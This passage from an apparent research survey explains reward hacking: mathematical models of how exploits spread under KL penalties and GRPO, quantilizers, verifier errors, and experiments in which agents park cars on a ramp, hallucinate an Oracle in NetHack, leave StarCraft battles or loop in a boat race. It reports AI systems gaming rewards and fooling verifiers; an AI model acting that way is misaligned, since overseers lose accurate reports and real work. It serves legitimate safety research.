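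Suppose a policy raises its average reward by producing, with probability 1/T, outputs whose error exceeds a threshold T. Raising T makes these outputs rarer but increases the error in each one, so the gain in average reward stays roughly the same. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends on how likely that policy was to produce such errors. In the table, that probability is 1/T³ for the heavy tail and e^(−T) for the light tail.

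| Threshold, T | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting policy. If true utility has a light tail, such a policy achieves almost no more of it than the starting policy. In the table, the average reward rises by about 1.3 to 1.5 in the heavy-tailed case and by about 1 in the light-tailed case. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain remains. In the last row, the policy exploits only one time in a thousand, but the exploit accounts for the whole gain in reward.

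With a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in reward. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility grows without limit as β approaches 0. For example, suppose true utility V and error X are independent and both follow bell curves. If they have the same standard deviation, on average half of any unusually high score comes from true utility. If X has three times the standard deviation of V, the share is one tenth, but true utility still rises with the score.

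Independence is a strong assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility, V, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from outputs with V of at most 1, so stricter selection can't raise V much beyond that, even though the error has a light tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without assuming independence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which optimisation stays useful if true utility has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

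Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high rewards also found little to exploit. Using the best string it found 1% of the time would raise a policy's average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

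These measurements are puzzling because independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause over-optimisation, yet other researchers have measured it in language models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true utility. They don't claim that training would find the policies in their heavy-tail theorem, but they consider the danger greater when developers hold KL divergence at a fixed level. A bounded reward, such as a test suite that gives 0 or 1, rules out the heavy-tail failure, but exploits can still take over, as the β table shows.

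Later work has mostly extended this theory without repeating the measurements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, still describe common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which stretches the extremes without changing the ranking of outputs. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the altered rewards and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the scores it gave rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, which punish large increases in any output's probability more severely, the scores typically rose and levelled off.

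They also point to attacks that search for meaningless strings of tokens with abnormally high rewards. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text could therefore be heavy-tailed on the outputs a policy reaches by exploiting it.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured the tails of reward distributions using 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. However, they scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored close to the maximum. They therefore didn't test whether rare errors can be enormous, but their results suggest that the risk from a given amount of optimisation pressure varies between prompts.

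### Limiting exploitation by design

A quantilizer limits exploitation without any assumption about how highly an exploit scores. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by expected utility under its objective, then picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

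A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any action as the base distribution is. If humans would use an exploit one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses it at most 1% of the time, however high the exploit scores. If costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For example, if human actions have an expected cost of 0.4 units, the quantilizer's is at most 4 with q = 0.1 and at most 40 with q = 0.01. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee for every such cost function achieves higher expected utility.

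However, the agent gives up the highest-scoring actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of performance. If the proxy never underrates an action and overrates human actions by k on average, then the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. Suppose the proxy scores of human actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01.

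| Share of actions, q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (pure imitation) | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as q shrinks, but the guarantee is best when q is around 3%. To choose q well, designers would need to estimate k, the part of performance that their proxy leaves out.

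The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If ordinary human actions already carry a large expected cost, a limit of ten times that cost offers little protection. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes three successive decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans would restore the limit of ten, but it would require a base distribution over plans. Carey adds that the guarantee fails if there is no limit to how much the proxy can underrate actions. A quantilizer might then discard actions that are valuable for reasons the proxy misses.

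Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, with 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise this proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximising agents in all three tasks. Compared with imitating the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and playing pinball.

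## Mathematical models of how an exploit spreads during training

Models of training dynamics describe how training arrives at the policy that the theorems about limited optimisation predict for a given optimisation pressure. They help explain why an exploit can stay almost invisible for much of a training run and then become dominant a few dozen steps later.

### Two strategies

Suppose an agent exploits its reward with probability h and works honestly with probability 1 − h. Exploits earn an average reward of r_E, and honest attempts earn r_H. One simple training rule multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(ηr) at every step, where r is the strategy's reward and η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling divides both by the same number, so each step multiplies the odds of exploitation, h/(1 − h), by exp(η(r_E − r_H)). The logarithm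 of the odds therefore changes by the same amount at every step:

log[h_t/(1 − h_t)] = log[h₀/(1 − h₀)] + η(r_E − r_H)t

When the steps are small, h changes at the rate ηh(1 − h)(r_E − r_H). This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection, where a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average. The factor h(1 − h) is small when exploits are rare, because training has few of them to reinforce, and when they are nearly universal, because few honest attempts are left to displace.

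Suppose the agent initially exploits one time in a thousand, and the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step.

| Step | Log-odds | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 23 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 47 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 69 | 0 | 50% |
| 91 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 115 | 4.6 | 99% |

Someone who reads 100 outputs from step 20 has a 48% chance of finding no exploits. At step 60, about 29% of outputs are exploits.

Under this rule, training for longer has the same effect as loosening a KL penalty. The policy after t steps is exactly the optimal policy under a penalty of strength β = 1/(ηt). If the exploit earns 1 more reward than honest work and η is 0.1, training for 100 steps and optimizing fully with β = 0.1 both give a hack rate of 96%.

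### How far "sudden" depends on the scale

The log-odds of hacking rise in a straight line throughout this run, although the hack rate appears to jump, rising by less than one percentage point in the first 23 steps and by 80 points between steps 47 and 91. The rate is the better guide to how much harm the agent is doing now, while the log-odds show that nothing about the process changed at step 47. A straight line in log-odds through 0.1% at step 0 and 1% at step 23 also predicts a rate of 50% at step 69, but measuring a rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of outputs. The date of onset depends on the threshold. It is step 23 with a threshold of 1%, and step 69 with the 50% used by Deng and colleagues, who predict onset before training by simulating the shares of different behaviours step by step.

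However, the line is straight only under this training rule. A neural network gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Plain gradient ascent adjusts an option's logit in proportion to how often the policy chooses it, so the log-odds of a rare exploit barely move at first. Many language models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Dividing partly offsets the exploit's rarity, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers earn the same reward.

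The table compares the three rules when exploits always earn 1 and honest work earns 0, with the learning rates set so that all three reach 50% at step 69.

| Hack rate | Steady log-odds | GRPO | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Step 23 | Step 48 | Step 62 |
| 10% | Step 47 | Step 63 | Step 68 |
| 50% | Step 69 | Step 69 | Step 69 |
| 90% | Step 91 | Step 75 | Step 70 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 44 steps under the steady rule, 12 under GRPO and about 2 under plain gradient ascent. Under the last two rules, the log-odds also rise at an increasing rate, so the jump is not only an effect of the probability scale. Rare exploits also take far longer to spread under these two rules. With the same learning rates, an exploit that starts at one in a million reaches 50% at step 138 under the steady rule, but only at about step 2,200 under GRPO and step 68,000 under plain gradient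 ascent.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling training time brings GRPO's log-odds close to a straight line again. The rescaled time advances slowly whenever either good or bad answers are rare. A suitable time scale can thus make almost any takeover look gradual, but developers pay for ordinary training steps and check their models at ordinary intervals.

### Random errors in the verifier

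Rad and colleagues mainly ask how much verifier error GRPO can tolerate. They describe a verifier by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between them, J = TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index, and it is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

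Let b be the share of bad answers to a prompt and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, b changes over time as follows:

db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is above 0, bad answers die out, and verifier noise affects only how quickly, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". If J is below 0, bad answers take over. If J is 0, their share stays constant. Adding a KL penalty makes the outcome partial rather than all-or-nothing, with b settling strictly between 0 and 1.

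The full model includes several correct approaches and several wrong ones. When J is positive, the correct approach with the largest initial share eventually displaces the other correct ones, even though all of them earn the same reward, because the policy samples it most often and training therefore reinforces it most often. The wrong approaches all shrink, and their shares become more equal. When J is negative, the signs in the equations reverse, so the most common wrong approach tends to displace the others.

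To test the flip at J = 0, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with a test suite, then randomly reversed some of the verdicts. They used no KL penalty and repeated each run five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after 1,410 steps |
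|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the equation in every row. The equation also gives the right order for the two verifiers with J = 0.3, because accepting many wrong programs makes rewards more variable at first, which raises σ and slows learning. It predicts the size of the collapse less well. If every problem started at the average accuracy, accuracy should initially have changed nearly eight times as fast with J = 0.3 and no false positives as with J = −0.1, but it rose 3.2 points with the first verifier and fell 12.6 with the second. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a worsening model writes longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0, lowering J further. The runs were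 too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

### Loopholes that always pay

When random flips give every wrong answer the same chance of a reward, a policy can't learn which wrong answers to give, but it can learn to use a loophole that rewards one kind every time. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 0.1% are exploits and the rest are ordinary mistakes, and the verifier errs only by accepting the exploits. It accepts one wrong answer in 800, so J is 0.999 and the verifier looks almost perfect. But if exploits gradually replace the ordinary mistakes, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues' equation allows error rates to drift, but they held the rates fixed in their experiments and assumed that all wrong approaches share the same false-positive rate.

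Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

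Both words earned the same reward, but the models that learned them behaved differently. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still did most of the arithmetic correctly, while models that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues therefore compare the accuracy of answers containing a trigger with that of other answers to the same problem. Common triggers that went with poor answers caused a collapse. Common triggers that went with good answers caused a plateau, because nearly every answer soon earned full reward and little training signal remained. Exploitation, measured by hack rate, can be almost complete in both cases, but its severity is very different.

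The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted only close answers on one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at first, but final accuracy was worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors pushed the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

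These researchers planted their loopholes, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors that were already in a published test suite and recur on the same tasks. Such errors can persist without spreading. Gupta and Joshi describe leaky Python tests that raised training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

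### Correct answers, hacks and rejected answers

Gupta and Joshi think the largest gap in this field is the lack of a matching theory for exploitable errors under GRPO. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) provides part of such a theory, but for plain gradient ascent instead of GRPO. It divides answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that pass the verifier (hacks, H), and rejected ones (N). The verifier accepts every correct answer, so correct answers and hacks earn the same reward.

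Let A be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Training always raises A, but q can rise or fall. The share of correct answers can grow even when q rises. If A goes from 60% to 80% while q goes from 10% to 20%, the share of correct answers rises from 54% to 64%. It falls only if accepted hacks, as a share of all answers, grow by more than A does.

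To find when q grows, Moya and colleagues give each group a vector, s, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer then change at this rate:

A(1 − A)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive. Its second term is the hack bias, which is never negative. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the bias grows with q if the vectors stay the same. The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, training might teach a coding model to attend closely to the inputs in the visible tests. This helps it write correct programs,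 but it might help it even more to write programs that work only on those inputs. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning to answer correctly holds hacks back.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, Moya and colleagues could set both terms exactly. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the answers.

| Initial hacked share, q | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
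|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Falls |

The tipping point here is a hacked share of 25%, but it also depends on the rejected answers. With q at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers moved the initial leakage to +1 or −3. Correctness rose briefly and then fell when the initial leakage was +1, but it rose throughout when the initial leakage was −3.

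Growth can be self-reinforcing, since more hacks increase the hack bias, which favours more hacks. This growth may not continue, because the vectors change as the network learns, and leakage may start to disfavour hacks. The factor A(1 − A) also shrinks as acceptance approaches 100%. At 99% acceptance it is one twenty-fifth of its value at 50%, so q may almost stop changing while it is still well below 100%.

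Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, hacks had almost completely replaced correct answers, although they earned no more reward. The verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

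### What the models predict

An exploit that consistently earns more reward than honest work tends to take over. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a version of this for a model that mixes fixed policies and learns only their weights. The weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. Selection can also spread behaviour that was neither rewarded nor penalised. They fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters, Alice, who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob, who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to 0%.

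But an exploit's advantage may not last, because honest attempts usually succeed more often as the agent improves at the real task. Consider an exploit under the steady rule that starts at a rate of one in a thousand, with log-odds that initially rise by 0.1 per step. If its advantage halves every 20 steps, the hack rate levels off at 1.8%. If it halves every 50 steps, the rate levels off at 58%, and if it halves every 100 steps, at 99.9%. Exploitation can therefore stay partial without a KL penalty, at a level that depends on how fast the exploit spreads relative to how fast honest skill improves. These figures may somewhat understate exploitation, since an agent that mostly exploits gets less practice at the real task and may improve more slowly.

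When an exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer, the outcome depends on the training rule and the starting point. Under the steady rule, the ratio of hacks to correct answers never changes. In an example from Moya and colleagues, which uses plain gradient ascent with one logit for each group, whichever of the two is more common increases its lead. If 30% of answers are correct, 10% are hacks and 60% are rejected, their equations imply that about 95% will be correct and 4% hacks by the time the verifier accepts 99%. If the two starting shares are swapped, hacks end at 95%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among policies with equal reward in their mixture, the more common one also increases its lead. A rare exploit that earns no more than a correct answer should therefore usually lose out to correct answers, unless it is easier to learn or leakage favours it.

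An exploit that the agent never tries can't earn reward, so training can't reinforce it directly. In Rad and colleagues' equations, an approach that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero, but a limited number of samples can have much the same effect. With 256 outputs per step, an exploit that occurs once in a million outputs has only a 3.5% chance of appearing in the first 138 steps, although under the steady rule it would reach 50% by then. Egashira and colleagues found something similar with rare phrases as triggers. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers became rarer during training, although the verifier would have accepted any answer that contained them. An untried exploit can still become more likely if training rewards related behaviour, because the two share the network's parameters.

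### Simplifying assumptions

The equations describe averages over infinitely many samples and assume very small training updates. Real runs use small groups of answers, so chance can eliminate a rare exploit or give it an early lead. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, and the size of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Most training software also uses optimisers that rescale and smooth the updates, which can change when an exploit spreads.

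Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model training using only the policy's average reward. Their curve starts slowly and then levels off, and it closely fits the training reward of three language models. An S-shaped reward curve is therefore normal in GRPO and isn't evidence of an exploit. Moya and colleagues go further and prove that when the verifier accepts hacks and correct answers alike, the training record, including the verifier's verdicts, can't be used to tell whether any hacks exist. Detecting hacks requires outside information about correctness. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in the digit task and used the results to correct each update, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

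The models also hold the verifier and the list of possible strategies fixed. In practice, designers close loopholes during training, and an agent working on long tasks may combine steps into exploits that nobody listed. A curve for one prompt is a poor guide to the average over many tasks. As in the earlier ten-task example, that average can climb slowly because exploits with different starting probabilities take over at different times.

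## Experiments with agents trained on hand-written rewards

The models of training described so far start with a list of strategies that already includes the exploit. In a simulator experiment, a neural network has to find the exploit by trial and error.

Pan and colleagues did the first systematic study of this kind, in four environments. Depending on the environment, the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, sets social-distancing rules during a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, flies a plane along a river in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained networks on them, varying the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

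Some of the proxies give the right goals the wrong weights. Others omit a goal or replace it with a different quantity, and one measures too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell as networks grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
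| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Replaced goal | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Narrow scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Omitted goal | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Replaced goal | No | No |
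| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Replaced goal | Yes | No |

### What the larger networks did

In the traffic case with a replaced goal, cars join a highway from a ramp. Small networks merged normally, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp, which kept the highway clear for the larger number of cars already on it. Suppose all 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second if the last one merges, while the other 19 travel at 30 if it stays parked. Parking raises the average speed from 25 to 28.5, although one car never arrives. A car that merged very slowly would probably score worse than either, because it would hold up everyone behind it. Agents therefore have little reason to do anything between merging normally and parking.

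When the COVID-19 proxy reward omitted political consequences, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a worse outcome because early restrictions may be unpopular.

In the diabetes case, true reward fell without a sudden change. The proxy is a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels, and the true reward is based on the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Even so, the larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall. An agent can exploit this proxy by raising the dose a little at a time, without switching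 to a separate strategy. The patient was also healthier, so the result is a loss only when judged by cost.

One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew better and survived longer. This earned them points for passing checkpoints, so true reward rose along with the proxy. Some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continues, which lets it survive without firing. A "no" in the table means that true reward did not fall as networks grew, but some individual agents may still have exploited the proxy.

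### Which flaws cause a loss

True reward fell for one of the four proxies with a wrong weight and for three of the four that replaced or omitted a goal. These are too few proxies to establish a rule, but there is a reason to expect the difference. A proxy with a wrong weight still penalises everything the designers dislike, so an exploit must gain enough reward to outweigh the penalty. If the proxy ignores commute time, the car on the ramp can wait forever without being penalised.

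Replacing the true goal with a proxy does no damage if the best way to raise the proxy also serves the true goal, as in Riverraid. When it does cause damage, the loss is more likely to be sudden if the exploit is a distinct strategy, such as parking, than if the agent does more of something useful, such as giving insulin.

Agents can exploit a proxy reward even when it correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times each and calculated the correlation between the two rewards across runs. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training, but it was usually still high. Only the average-speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation. A designer could therefore see the two rewards rise and fall together from run to run while training made the agent worse on average.

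### How sharp the transitions are

Pan and colleagues plot true reward against network size, with size on a logarithmic axis, which can make a change among large networks look more abrupt than it would on an ordinary axis. Suppose the axis runs from 100 to 1 million parameters, and an agent's behaviour changes as its network grows from 300,000 to 900,000 parameters. That change takes up 12% of the logarithmic axis but would take up 60% of an ordinary one. A change between 10,000 and 30,000 parameters would also take up 12% of the logarithmic axis, but only 2% of an ordinary one.

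The small number of networks also limits the detail in the curves. Pan and colleagues list between 10 and 23 trained policies per task. If ten network sizes were spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, each would be 2.8 times as large as the one before. A gradual decline between two neighbouring sizes would look like a sudden drop.

The change in behaviour is better evidence of a transition than the shape of the curve, because parking and merging are different strategies regardless of how the axis is scaled. A developer whose next model is several times larger than the last could also see the whole change in one step, even if it would look gradual across intermediate sizes.

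Pan and colleagues tested three other kinds of optimisation pressure, each in one environment. In Riverraid, an agent trained on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little first gained true reward, then lost it as training continued. This kind of flaw had caused no loss as networks grew, so a proxy that looks safe with larger networks may still fail under longer training. In the traffic simulator, rounding the agent's actions to finer rather than coarser steps left proxy reward about the same but lowered true reward. In the COVID-19 simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, and true reward fell slightly.

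### Bounded loops and bugs that replace the task

In games, the harm from reward exploitation depends heavily on which exploit an agent finds. Dharna and colleagues describe two exploits, both from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. In one exploit, the agents learned to let enemies with regenerating shields recover and then attack them again instead of finishing them off. This works only against units with regenerating shields, and the agents still have to fight.

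In experiments without this reward for damage, agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they looked at the agents' behaviour. Leaving the battle had replaced the whole task. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how the software handled the boundary.

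An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack also replaced its intended task with an exploit. It had to reach a character called the Oracle, who is several levels down, and it appeared to succeed 40% of the time. But it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so monsters keep changing appearance. The success check passed whenever a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that their algorithm did because it explored more effectively.

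The StarCraft loop could take up much of a battle, but improving the agents' fighting would still be useful, whereas it would make no difference to an agent that has left the battle. Counting exploits would not distinguish between these two cases.

### Comparing agents with a baseline

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare an agent with a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The proxy must correlate positively with true reward (with correlation r) across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as when an agent optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

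They tested this definition in versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Agents in the "restricted" column were trained on the proxy but penalized for visiting different states or taking different actions than the base policy.

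| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, unrestricted | Proxy, restricted | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unrestricted training on the proxies made every agent worse than its base policy, often by far more than training on the true reward would have improved it. Restricted agents trained on the same proxies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

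The restriction uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which grows especially fast when an agent visits states that the base policy rarely reaches. If the agent visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits, and the proxy rises by p standard deviations, true reward must change by at least (p − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and p = 1, a divergence of 1 guarantees that true reward improves by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so true reward could fall.

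A penalty on each action's probability, the usual method for language models, worked less well. In the diabetes simulator, the best results with such penalties were −73,400 and −74,800, slightly below the base policy. Exploitation that is slight at every step can be severe over the whole run. For example, giving a little less insulin at each decision eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

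These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and designers normally couldn't measure true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also found that agents trained this way sometimes still visited states the base policy never reached, where the correlation guarantees nothing. The network that estimated the divergence had been undertrained, and these visits became much rarer once it was trained more thoroughly. Liu and colleagues also trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with a chosen correlation, which improved the agents' worst-case results.

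Another approach is to repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a proxy can lead to very poor behaviour even when only a few of its rewards need correcting. Their method uses preferences between the trained agent's runs and a reference policy's runs to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. It produced agents that outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. Training for longer on the repaired rewards maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually worsened it in the diabetes simulator. They generated the preferences from the true reward, so human judgements might repair a proxy less reliably.

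### Language models in gridworlds

The tomato task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that have a hidden score as well as the reward the agent observes. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, earned high observed rewards but low hidden scores in four of these environments. In the boat race, for example, they moved back and forth instead of completing laps.

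In the boat race described in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction. Stepping on and off one arrow therefore earns 1 point every two steps, while the hidden score stays at zero. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 points. Both strategies average half a point per step, so the proxy reward does not favor the exploit over honest laps.

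In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text for language models and limited each run to 50 steps. Without training on the task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. GPT-5-mini made some progress but also fell into the back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward of 9 and a hidden score of 13. Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models on the observed reward alone.

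| Task and model size | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 7 billion parameters | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat race, 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |
| Absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning widens the gap between the observed reward and the hidden score without improving the hidden score. The gap did widen, but the hidden score also rose in every row of their results. These models were not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because their hidden scores ended higher than those of their starting policies. But the boat-race models scored nearly 50 points lower than an agent that completes laps.

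Since loops and laps earn the same observed reward, the boat race mainly tests which strategy a model finds first. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models found the loop immediately and never sampled the lap strategy. This fits the models of training in which the more common of two equally rewarded strategies increases its lead.

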